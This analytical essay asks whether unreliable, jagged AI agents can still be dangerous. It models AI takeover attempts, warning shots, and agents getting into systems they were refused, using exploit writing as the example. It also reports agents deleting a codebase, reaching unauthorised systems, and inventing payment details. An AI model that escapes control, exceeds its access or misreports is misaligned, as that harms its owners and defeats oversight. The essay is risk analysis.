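# Uneven Abilities and Dangerous Competence in Unreliable AI Agents

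## The claim that unreliability limits harm, and the reply

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. For example, an agent can book a flight by opening the airline's site, comparing fares, filling in the form and paying, while a chatbot would only answer questions about flights. Companies released many more agents from 2025 on, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. These agents do some difficult things very well but fail at things that most office workers do without thinking. Some people who study AI risk hold that a system that fails so often cannot do much damage. Others think these failures don't matter, because an agent needs only the skills that a particular harm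 requires.

Suppose a firm tests an agent on 100 routine office tasks, such as expense claims, calendar changes and supplier forms, and the agent finishes 40. Then suppose someone gives the same agent the source code of a widely used server program, and it finds a flaw and writes a working program that takes over the server. How dangerous is this agent?

The 40% is the agent's average success rate, the share of a fixed set of tasks that it completes, with every task counted equally. This is only a rough measure of reliability, which is how dependably an agent does what someone asks across repeated runs, changed conditions and different tasks. A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could abuse, and an exploit is a working program or input that abuses it. Writing exploits is a dangerous capability, meaning skill at a task that can cause serious harm, however well or badly the agent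 does other tasks. An agent like this one also has a jagged capability profile. Its abilities are much more uneven than a human's, so it can be expert at one task and fail at an easy one.

The average almost completely hides that profile. If the firm added exploit writing as a 101st task, going from no skill to perfect skill at it would raise the average by only about one percentage point. To cause harm with an exploit, an attacker also has to pick a target, get in, stay unnoticed and use the access. These stages form a harm pathway, a sequence in which every stage must succeed before a particular harm occurs. Much of the dispute is about whether an unreliable agent can complete one.

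### Execution, access and detection

The claim that unreliability limits harm comes in three forms, and a person can hold one without the others. The execution form is that harmful plans are long, so an error-prone agent will make a mistake somewhere along the way. The access form is that people withhold passwords, money and machinery from agents they do not trust. The detection form is that people notice clumsy attempts, stop them and prepare for the next one.

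The pseudonymous blogger titotal has repeatedly argued that unreliable AI would struggle with execution, including in *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans.) *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) restates the argument, claiming that some minds at every known level of intelligence sometimes act foolishly. For example, Richard Smalley won a Nobel prize in chemistry and late in life became an old earth creationist. An AI system could likewise be superhuman at mathematics and hopeless at geopolitics. Taking over the world would require skill at both, along with engineering on a huge scale and forecasts of how billions of people will react. The system could learn some of what it needs to know only by experimenting, which would risk exposing it.

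In May 2023, titotal's *The bullseye framework* had made a similar general case against AI doom. It argued that a catastrophe of that size requires a system with both the goal of causing it and the ability to do so, and that discussion of AI risk has focused on the goal. If the ability is much harder to acquire, there may be a long period in which some flawed systems aim to take over but none can.

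The harm in these essays is the defeat of humanity, and their argument depends mostly on how many steps that would take, because an unreliable agent could fail at any of them. An agent has fewer chances to fail when a harm takes fewer steps. The essays therefore give less support for concluding that the agent in the invented case could not do something such as break into a hospital's records.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar point from engineering. They describe risk as generally rising with autonomy, generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence in a domain, and they consider systems high in all three the hardest to control. They give the example of a hypothetical future self-driving car that outperforms any human driver. It would have high autonomy and high intelligence, but its low generality would make the risk of loss of control negligible. Loss of control here means that AI systems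 come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The example covers only one imaginary car and one kind of risk, though people sometimes stretch it to weak AI in general, and the car could still injure someone. Bengio and colleagues judge that the capabilities of AI agents in 2026 remain insufficient for a loss of control, though evidence for several of the component skills is growing.

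The access form of the claim depends more on how people behave than on any property of the agent. Bengio and colleagues give it some support by naming uncertainty about the reliability, security and trustworthiness of agents as a barrier to adoption. But they also observe that users can now easily get agents that control a whole computer, often with broad access to private files or email, so distrust holds back only some people. They cite an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. When an agent's permissions are wide enough, its incompetence is itself the source of the harm. titotal gives the extreme example of a programmable calculator, which could kill billions if somebody connected it to nuclear launch systems.

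The most useful part of titotal's argument concerns detection. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* is named after a video-game clip in which one player charges in before the team is ready and ruins the plan. titotal argues that overconfident AI systems will attack before competent ones do and fail, and that these failures will serve as "warning shots" that bring on regulation and better defences.

The argument uses a toy model in which a thousand hostile systems each estimate how many years of preparation they need for an attack to have, for example, an 80% chance of success. The correct answer is ten years, and the estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of two years. Each system attacks once its estimated preparation time has passed. Only the lowest estimate matters for a warning, because it determines when the first attack comes. The lowest of a thousand draws from a normal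 distribution tends to fall about 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, which puts the first attack at 10 − 3.1 × 2 = 3.8 years, the most common result in titotal's runs. With ten systems, the most common time is 7.5 years. With only three, the first attack has a decent chance of coming on time and an equal chance of coming four or more years early.

In another version, developers release the systems one after another over five years, and later systems need less preparation and estimate more accurately how much they need. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. To let the AI side win, titotal had to spread the releases over 50 years and set the preparation needed at first to 100 years, so that even the rash early systems were still plotting when the accurate later ones arrived.

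The author calls all of this speculation, and the numbers are illustrative. The essay gives too little attention to its assumption that the systems make their errors independently. A thousand copies of one model would presumably share most of their errors, so the effective number of independent systems could be closer to three than to a thousand. The author does consider the worry that weak early attacks might make people complacent, and replies that a series of steadily stronger attacks would alert anyone.

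titotal also concedes in the essay that failed attackers can kill many people before they fail. Goals short of world conquest, such as seizing a company or robbing a vault, are easier and attract more people, so titotal expects flawed but powerful AI to achieve them much earlier. The detection form of the claim, as its best advocate puts it, is that unreliability limits the largest harms. It implies that smaller harms will occur, and even depends on some of them, because without an attack there is no warning.

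### Narrow skill is enough

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay from the AI news site Transformer, gives the shortest version of the reply. Transformer argues that a malicious expert who wants a new bioweapon doesn't need AGI, only a model with strong biological skills. AGI is also unnecessary for running damaging cyberattacks at scale or helping non-experts build a dirty bomb. If progress stays uneven, Transformer expects the first society-wide risks to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

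Transformer grants that some risks, including loss of control, do rely on AGI. So its disagreement with titotal is smaller than the titles suggest, since titotal is mostly discussing an AI system that takes over by itself, while Transformer is mostly discussing people who use one.

The essay offers examples rather than measurements, but the examples contain an argument against the execution form of the claim. The expert in the bioweapon example can order the materials, run the laboratory and notice when the model's output is nonsense. A person who takes over the stages at which the model fails can complete a pathway that the model could not complete alone. The relevant measure is then uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI help than without it, and an agent's solo success rate is a poor guide to that.

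In her conference talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner asks why AI abilities are so uneven and whether they will stay that way. Her examples come from models of 2024 and 2025, so the specific failures may be out of date. Models that scored around 50% on a set of PhD-level science questions struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture cross once or twice. A Claude model that ran a small shop at Anthropic, its developer, set prices and took orders, but also passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15, invented payment details and sold metal cubes at a loss.

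Toner gives several reasons to expect this unevenness to last. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, which is why models have improved much faster at mathematics and code than at event planning. Models are also easier to use when the work comes as text that a user can paste in, ideally a codebase, than when it is scattered across clumsy university finance portals, outdated guidance and colleagues who know whom to ask for an exception. Hostile settings are harder for models than cooperative ones, and physical tasks are harder than cognitive ones.

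Toner does not discuss exploits. Her criteria fit them rather well, though. Source code is text, and an exploit either works or it doesn't, which a computer can check. Expense claims run through exactly the kind of portal she describes. If she is right, the agent in the invented case is no freak: the features of office work that defeat it are mostly absent from the task of writing an exploit. (Using the exploit against a live network, with defenders watching, is another matter.)

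This argument starts from a premise that both writers accept, that competence in one domain is weak evidence of competence in another. titotal concludes that even a brilliant system will be incompetent at some step toward world domination. But the premise also implies that a system that does office work badly may be very good at something dangerous.

Toner also expects teams of humans and AI, sometimes called centaurs, to remain useful for a long time, because people can compensate for the AI's weaknesses. She has legitimate work in mind, but the same reasoning applies to illegitimate work. She calls her implications tentative and allows that the people who expect jaggedness to disappear might be right. She insists only that continued jaggedness would not make the future dull or safe.

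### Where Narayanan and Kapoor stand

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on *AI as Normal Technology*, stress the gap between what AI systems can do and what they do reliably. Narayanan, speaking for himself, rejects the claim that unreliability keeps people safe, though their work could easily be cited to support it. He does so in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 dialogue in which he and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, argue over how quickly AI will change the world.

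Narayanan uses the gap between capability and reliability to explain slow adoption. When GPT-4 came out, he recalls, everyone expected working assistants within a week because they thought only capability mattered. Unreliability got in the way, as did missing context, cost, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent. Errors also matter more in some tasks than in others. A research tool can write a useful report even if it makes mistakes, but a shopping agent that makes mistakes is spending real money. He therefore expects the effects of AI to spread gradually, over decades.

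On safety, however, Narayanan says that "we should assume every model will be capable of escape and self-reproduction." He says this partly to be conservative and partly because he prefers resilience. If weak models escape first, people can build defences and strengthen them as the threat grows. But if safety depends on no model ever escaping, the first to escape may be a very strong one, and nobody will have had any practice in responding. This resembles titotal's warning shots, but Narayanan relies on defences that people build and keep improving, not on the models being incapable.

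Cotra's first objection is that adoption is slow because the most cautious users, such as those in medicine and law, are slow. Harm needs only one early use somewhere, and illegitimate users won't wait for regulators or for their own trust to grow. An office manager's caution seems creditable, but it doesn't restrain a criminal, who decides separately. The criminal may not have to wait long for a capable model either, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months. Cotra's second objection is that unreliability could end abruptly. She thinks agents lack one or two key abilities, above all noticing and correcting their own mistakes, and that once those reach human level, the rest may follow without years of incremental work. Narayanan's view is not far from hers here. He thinks a long wait is the most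 likely outcome but not logically necessary.

### What would count as evidence

Narayanan is unusually specific about what would change his mind. A shopping or wedding-planning agent that was reliable but too slow and expensive to sell would be "super convincing", because he doesn't expect cost to remain an obstacle for long. On harm, he would accept several kinds of evidence, none of which is an average success rate. He would look for signs that the balance in cybersecurity shifts towards attackers as models improve. He wants regular contests between automated attack and automated defence, like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016. Cotra asks him about a randomised trial showing that AI can talk ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. If that happened, he would see a case for some version of a pause in AI development, provided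 the evidence was compelling and a pause would really keep the capability from attackers.

Agents that do the dangerous part well are the best test of the execution form. If they write good exploits but still fail before causing harm, even with a person helping, that supports the claim. The claim is weakened if an agent that does poorly at office work completes a whole attack in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or measuring attacks. Growing time horizons also weaken it, because long tasks are where agents should break down if the execution form is right. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

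The number of attempts also matters. An employer who needs the job done properly every time cares about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an attacker can retry, one success is enough, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent with a low pass^k can therefore still have a high enough pass@k to be dangerous, unless its failed attempts alert defenders.

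The access form of the claim would be stronger if there were evidence that owners cut an agent's permissions after it fails, and that malicious users cannot obtain capable models. Unreliable agents with wide permissions count against it, as do agents that reach systems nobody gave them access to, which happened in several incidents in 2026. Evidence for the detection form would show that clumsy failures come before serious successes, that people notice the failures at the time, and that they then tighten defences. An intrusion discovered months later in old logs would support the reply, however badly the agent carried it out.

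## Theory: when failure limits harm

The execution form of the claim rests on multiplying the chances of success at each step. Suppose a harmful plan has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and any single mistake ruins the plan. The plan then succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 90% of steps right would finish a 32-step plan with probability 0.9^32, or about 3.4%. (These numbers are illustrative, as are all others below that don't come from a named source.) An agent can therefore be good at every step and still nearly always fail at a long plan, which is why titotal puts so much weight on the number of steps needed to conquer the world.

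Economists know this as the O-ring model. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In the model, a firm makes its product in n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker does a task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of making the product worthless. Mistakes are independent, so expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. Within one chain of production, a firm can't make up for low skill by adding workers, for example by hiring two mediocre chefs in place of a good one.

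In this model, small differences in skill also produce very large differences in output, which Kremer uses to help explain the wage gap between rich and poor countries. The protection from compounding errors is therefore real but can disappear quickly. If the illustrative agent's chance of succeeding at each step improves from 90% to 95%, its chance of finishing the plan rises from 3.4% to 19%, and at 99% it is 72%. This makes Cotra's worry that unreliability might end abruptly look more plausible, because an agent that learns to catch its own mistakes improves at every step at once.

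A jagged agent can have a similarly low success rate for a different reason. If it gets 31 steps right 99% of the time and one step right only 5% of the time, it finishes the plan 3.7% of the time, about as often as the agent that is 90% reliable on every step. But if a person did the one weak step for it, its success rate would rise to 73%. The formula also assumes a fixed plan, whereas a planner that knows its own weak points can look for a route around them, if there is one.

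### Do agents have a half-life?

Some evidence suggests that agents fail in roughly this way. METR, a research non-profit, times skilled humans on tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) used these data to estimate time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple curve fits the same data about as well as the one Kwa and colleagues used. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. The agent therefore has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, which is equal to its 50% time horizon.

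If an agent's failure rate is constant over the course of a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. For the agent to succeed 90% of the time, tasks must be about a seventh as long as those it completes half the time, and for 99%, about a seventieth as long. Ord reads the fit of this model as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He claims only that the constant rate is roughly right for this one set of tasks, all of which a computer could score.

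*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 agent runs, also reports that success falls geometrically as tasks get longer. But it found that the speed of the decline depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model. Every model declined fastest in a type of task where one misapplied edit spoils everything that follows. In another type, the strongest models declined much more slowly. So p^n describes a plan well to the extent that one error ruins the rest of the plan, and plans differ a lot in this respect.

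Humans did not fit a constant failure rate even in Ord's first analysis. They succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant rate would give 0.4% success. (Ord's text puts the prediction at 6.25%, which seems to be a slip and understates the gap.) People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the curve may just mix people of different ability.

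In February 2026 Ord dropped the constant failure rate for AI agents too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he points to new fits with an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task proceeds. The fits put k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and at about 0.37 for humans. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which hinted at a falling rate because a constant one implies a factor of about three.

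The difference matters for long harmful tasks. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour attempts an eight-hour task. At a constant failure rate it succeeds 0.4% of the time, but with k = 0.6 it succeeds 9% of the time. Both rates are too low to be useful to an employer, but a criminal who can try again might find 9% attractive.

However, Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these curves can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task. METR's data include each task at only one length, so the curve compares different tasks. Suppose some tasks are easy per minute and others hard, and the failure rate within each is constant. Among the very long tasks, the agent will complete mostly the easy kind. The curve then flattens out as if the failure rate fell during each task, even though it stays constant. Ord raised the same possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao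 proves that the usual fitted curves are compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, because they show how much tasks differ from each other. Zhao finds no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the failure rate declines within a task. METR's older data release contains some evidence that the rate doesn't decline for the five frontier models, while in the newer release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. All of these inferences require assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify.

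The time a task takes a human may also be a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimate how difficult METR's tasks are for AI and find that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for an agent than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

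Agents usually fail at tasks far beyond their horizon, and none of these disputes changes that. But the disputes leave the remaining chance of success very uncertain, and an attacker would be relying on that chance. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in the task length they give for 99% success.

### What retries do to the calculation

In a variant of the 32-step plan, the agent notices when a step has failed and can try each step up to three times. Each try still fails with probability 0.1, but the agent fails a step only if all three tries fail, which happens with probability 0.1^3, or one in a thousand. The whole plan then succeeds 0.999^32 = 96.8% of the time, and the agent needs only about 36 tries on average to get through all 32 steps.

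The agent needs far fewer steps because it notices each failure at once. If it learned only at the end whether the plan had worked, it would have to repeat the whole plan, and would need 86 complete runs, or 2,752 steps, for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

Kremer's basic model assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a chain, which rules out this kind of repair. In digital work, quantity often can replace quality, because a spoiled attempt wastes little and the agent can start again from a copy. Kremer does discuss production in stages, where workers can catch a mistake before anyone wastes more effort on a defective item. Firms then put their best workers on the last stages, because a mistake there destroys the most value. Rembrandt, for example, let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, but painted the face and hands himself. An attacker has a similar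 reason to worry about late mistakes, since a blunder inside the victim's network can ruin the entire operation, while a bad draft of an exploit wastes only a little computing time.

If an agent succeeds at a single dangerous step with probability p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 95.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. Its chance of succeeding in all k attempts, called pass^k, is practically zero when k is 60.

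The two measures can rank real agents in opposite orders. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, tested a Gemini model and an Opus model on 25 tasks, with eight attempts at each. The Opus model completed six tasks on all eight attempts and the Gemini model completed none every time, so their pass^8 scores were 24% and 0%. But the Gemini model succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and the Opus model on 17, so the Gemini model led on pass@8, 76% to 68%. That two-task difference could easily be due to chance, but the more consistent agent is not necessarily more likely to succeed at least once.

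### When failures repeat themselves

The 95.4% figure holds only if the attempts are independent, and often they are not. Two hypothetical agents might each succeed in 5% of their attacks overall. The first has a 5% chance against any target, while the second always breaks into 5% of targets and never into the rest. If each makes 60 attempts on a single target picked at random, the first agent gets in 95.4% of the time. The second gets in only 5% of the time, because its other 59 attempts repeat the result of the first.

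If each agent instead makes one attempt on each of 60 different targets, both have a 95.4% chance of breaking at least one. The second agent would fail in the same way every time at a target it can't break, but each new target gives it another chance. Trying more targets helps the second agent only if they differ in whatever makes them easy or hard. Sixty servers running the same well-patched program are closer to one target than to sixty. The attacker also must not care who the victim is. A gang that wants ransom from anybody can move on to another target, but a spy who wants one ministry's files has to get past that ministry's defences.

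Real agents fall somewhere between these two. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when the success rate varies from problem to problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k is an upper bound on the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The correct calculation, also set out in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), finds the chance of total failure for each problem and then averages. The true chance of success can be much lower than the bound. For an illustrative average success rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.1 between attempts on the same problem, one of Bay and Yearick's formulas gives a 61% chance of at least one success in 60 attempts. Reaching 95% takes about 6,400 attempts, compared with 59 if attempts were independent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) traces this slow approach to problems with success rates so small that they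 stay unsolved through a very large number of attempts.

METR's data suggest that the correlation between an agent's attempts at the same task is substantial. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an agent's repeated runs of one task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Calculations like the 60 attempts above therefore overstate how much repeated attempts help against one target. But Bay and Yearick find that nearly all the correlation comes from differences between problems, and that one attempt has hardly any influence on the next. An agent whose chance against a particular target is above zero will therefore still succeed eventually if nothing stops it from trying.

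### Telling success from failure

Retries help only if someone can tell which attempt worked. An agent that produces 60 answers, three of them right, hasn't helped anyone who can't pick out the three. Bay and Yearick's main point is that as a model makes more attempts, the chance that at least one is correct keeps rising, but the ability to identify a correct one soon stops improving. Taking the most common answer doesn't solve the problem, because on hard questions that answer may be wrong, in which case more attempts only make the wrong choice more certain.

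An unreliable check is not much help either. Suppose that 5% of attempts succeed, and that a check approves every success but also 5% of the failures. Then only 51% of approved attempts are successes. That may be tolerable if using a failed one has no consequences, but it is a serious obstacle if each use takes a month of laboratory work or alerts the police.

Exploit writing is unusually well suited to unreliable agents because success is easy to check. An exploit lets someone do something the software should prevent, so an agent can test it by running it and seeing whether that thing is now possible. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), security researcher Sean Heelan gives two conditions under which an organisation's output at a task is limited only by how much computing it can buy. An agent must be able to search for solutions without human help,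 and it must have an accurate, fast and automatic way to verify them. He calls exploit development the ideal case, after an experiment in which his agents wrote working exploits for a previously unknown flaw. With one of the models, an attempt cost at most about $30, so 60 attempts would cost at most about $1,800.

Toner expects models to improve fastest at checkable tasks. So when a dangerous task is checkable, an agent is likely to be skilled at it and to be least limited by its remaining unreliability.

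Much of a cyberattack can't be tested by trial and error beforehand. In an analysis of AI and cybersecurity, the Golden Gate Institute separates narrow technical skills, such as finding a flaw or building an exploit, from broad skills whose success is harder to define. Its examples of broad skills include choosing suitable ransomware targets, keeping up a conversation with someone the attacker wants to deceive, and laundering the proceeds. An agent can't, for example, run many versions of a money-laundering scheme on a test machine and keep the one that works.

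Heelan draws a similar line between work that an agent can do offline and work that it must do in the victim's systems. Getting into a network, moving around it, staying there and taking data out all involve some trial and error, and a wrong move can end the attack. He says his experiments provide less information about these tasks. He suggests watching for an early sign of progress: companies selling agents that run other companies' live systems, where an agent can also make mistakes nobody can undo, such as deleting the production database. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had entirely automated such work, though he thought it would be odd if agents could learn it but not the corresponding parts of hacking.

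### The price of a failed attempt

The missing piece is what a failure costs the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the campaign with probability d, perhaps because defenders notice it and lock the attacker out. If a failure doesn't end the campaign, the attacker simply tries again. Call the chance of eventual success V. The attacker either succeeds now or fails, survives and is back at the start, so

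V = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)V,

which rearranges to

V = p / (p + d(1 − p)).

If the illustrative agent's p stays at 0.05, its chance of eventual success depends on how often the defenders end the campaign after a failure. If one failure in a hundred ends it (d = 0.01), the agent eventually succeeds 84% of the time. If one failure in five does (d = 0.2), it succeeds 21% of the time. If every failure does, V equals p, or 5%.

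The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of eventual success are the odds of success on one attempt divided by d. Making failures ten times less likely to end the campaign helps the attacker as much as improving the odds on each attempt tenfold. An average success rate measures only how often attempts fail, but in this model the chance that a failure ends the campaign matters just as much.

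The same reasoning quantifies the disagreement over long plans. Suppose the 90% reliable agent with 32 steps can now retry any step until it succeeds or a failure ends the plan. Applying the formula to each step shows that the agent finishes 3.4% of the time when any failure is fatal, as before, 49% of the time when a failure has a 20% chance of ending the plan, and 97% of the time when that chance is 1%. The execution form is therefore strongest when the detection form is also true. An agent's mistakes protect people mainly if somebody can see the mistakes and acts on them.

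The formula assumes that p and d stay the same from attempt to attempt. If failures are correlated, it overestimates V for an attacker who sticks to one target. Defenders who see a failed attack may also fix the flaw or warn others, making later attempts harder for everyone, which is the effect titotal hopes warning shots will have. But an attacker who practises on a private copy of the software faces a d of almost zero until the real attack begins, and defenders can't learn from those failures.

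### How an average misranks danger

Even without retries or detection, ranking two agents by average success rate can put them in the wrong order of danger. Suppose a test has 100 equally weighted tasks, 99 of them ordinary office tasks and one that requires writing an exploit. Suppose also that agent A succeeds on 90% of attempts at the ordinary tasks and 1% of attempts at the exploit, while agent B succeeds on 40% and 60%, respectively. A averages 89.1% and B averages 40.2%.

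A firm that wants its expense claims done should choose A, and the average is a sensible guide to that decision. But on a single attempt, B is 60 times as likely to produce a working exploit. A can still cause harm, because if its attempts are independent and easy to check, it would need 92 tries to match B's 60% chance of success.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) offers an alternative to the average that engineers still use. It analyses a risk by asking three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers for each scenario form a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the full set of triplets. For agent B, one scenario might be that a criminal uses its exploit to shut down a hospital, and another that B books the wrong flight. From B's average success rate, the firm can learn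 something about the likelihood of the wrong flight but almost nothing about the hospital scenario.

Weighting each task by the damage it could do still reduces risk to an average, and Kaplan and Garrick think that "a single number is not a big enough concept" for risk. Multiplying probability by consequence treats a small chance of a disaster as the same as a large chance of a nuisance. They prefer a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Two agents with the same expected damage can have very different curves if one often botches invoices and the other has a small chance of causing a catastrophe.

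Kaplan and Garrick's definition also limits the argument that narrow skill is enough to cause harm. They distinguish a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the likelihood that the danger turns into damage. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it in a liner is much less risky than crossing it in a rowboat. They write risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so more safeguards make the risk smaller but never zero. Agent B's 60% describes the hazard, not the chance of harm, because the rest of the harm pathway still has to succeed.

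A list of scenarios is never complete, as a critic of nuclear safety studies complained. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category for everything nobody has thought of and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. Leaving it out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. The category includes the harm an agent could do with a skill that nobody has tested.

### The gap in the access argument

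The access form of the claim is that people withhold access from agents they don't trust. Withholding access is a safeguard in this sense only if agents can't get access without being given it. Otherwise, the fact that nobody gave an agent access doesn't show that it has none.

Suppose an owner grants an agent access to a system with probability g, and an agent that is refused gets in anyway with probability s. The total chance of access is g + (1 − g)s. If the owner always refuses, g is zero and the chance is s. Refusal can't lower it further, because s depends on the agent's skill and the system's defences.

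Suppose s equals each agent's success rate at writing an exploit. This is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that an agent will try to get in whenever it is refused and that a working exploit is all it needs. If owners become more careful and cut g from 90% to 10%, agent A's total chance of access falls from 90.1% to 10.9%, but agent B's falls only from 96% to 64%. B's poor office work makes owners distrust it, so they are most likely to refuse B, even though refusal does the least to stop it.

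Restricting permissions is still useful. Restrictions prevent ordinary accidents, such as an agent deleting files it didn't need to touch, and they force a hostile agent to add a difficult step to its plan. Defenders can also catch an agent while it is trying to break in, so the detection formula applies to the break-in itself. Withholding access limits harm if the agent lacks the skill to obtain it and no user will hand it over, but office tests don't measure either condition.

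## Benchmarks: how uneven abilities are across tasks

Agents A and B were hypothetical, and B's mix of expert exploits and bungled office work was deliberately extreme. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models, give some idea of how closely real agents resemble B.

Researchers noticed that machine abilities were uneven long before they called them "jagged". In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that AI systems could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic, according to *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The word comes from Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who described a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023 after a field experiment with management consultants. AI made the consultants much better at some realistic tasks and worse at others that looked similar, according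 to the summary in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the phrase "jagged intelligence".

Most of this early interest was in people who use AI at work, for whom the danger is a few bad failures hidden by a good average. The worry about dangerous capabilities is that an agent could be very good at one dangerous skill even though its average is poor.

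### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure all this. People are uneven too, so they count a model as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern. For each task they calculate a z-score,

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores. A z-score of 1 therefore means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. A model can be so far above humans at one task that this task would swamp all the others, so they clip the z-scores at a limit such as 3. Anything above 3 counts as 3, and anything below −3 counts as −3.

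The clipped z-scores for all the tasks make up the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ],

where N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped z-score on task i and z̄ is the average of the clipped z-scores. A model with a J of 0 is perfectly smooth. It could be much better or much worse than people, as long as it is equally so at everything.

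As an example, the paper calculates J for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on two benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, a 15-question maths contest, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model scored 13.20. Its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, for a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, the next model, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its J was 0.91.

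These numbers are weak evidence about Gemini. Morris and colleagues offer them to illustrate the method and leave real measurement to future work. The human comparison groups also differ, since the paper treats only the maths group as experts. J is also very sensitive to the choice of tasks when there are few of them. Adding a third task on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score equalled its average on the first two would lower J from 1.50 to 1.23 without any change in the model.

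Gemini 3 Pro's abilities were more even than its predecessor's because its visual reasoning caught up, but its maths also improved. J can therefore fall while a model's strongest ability improves. If that ability were writing exploits, the model with the lower J would be better at hacking.

J also contains no information about which task the peak is in. Here are two invented models, with z-scores on five tasks:

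| Task | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit writing | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling meetings | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Visual puzzles | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| J | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the human baseline consists of security professionals and their scores follow a normal distribution, model P writes exploits better than about 98% of them. Model Q is very good at chess. Both models have the same mean and the same J, because neither formula takes into account which task each score comes from. Anyone who wants to know which model to worry about has to look at the profile of scores across tasks. If those scores are clipped, a z-score of 3 and a z-score of 10 look identical, and that difference could matter a great deal for exploit writing.

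### Which weaknesses protect people?

Morris and colleagues leave open whether a jagged model is more or less dangerous than a smooth one. They describe a "Golem Problem," in which a system with superhuman coding or scientific skill but little awareness of context may pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences, raising the risk of accidents and misuse. But a very jagged system may also be a specialist that can't carry out a complicated plan across several domains unless people fill the gaps in its abilities. They think such a system arguably poses less risk of autonomous loss of control than a smooth one.

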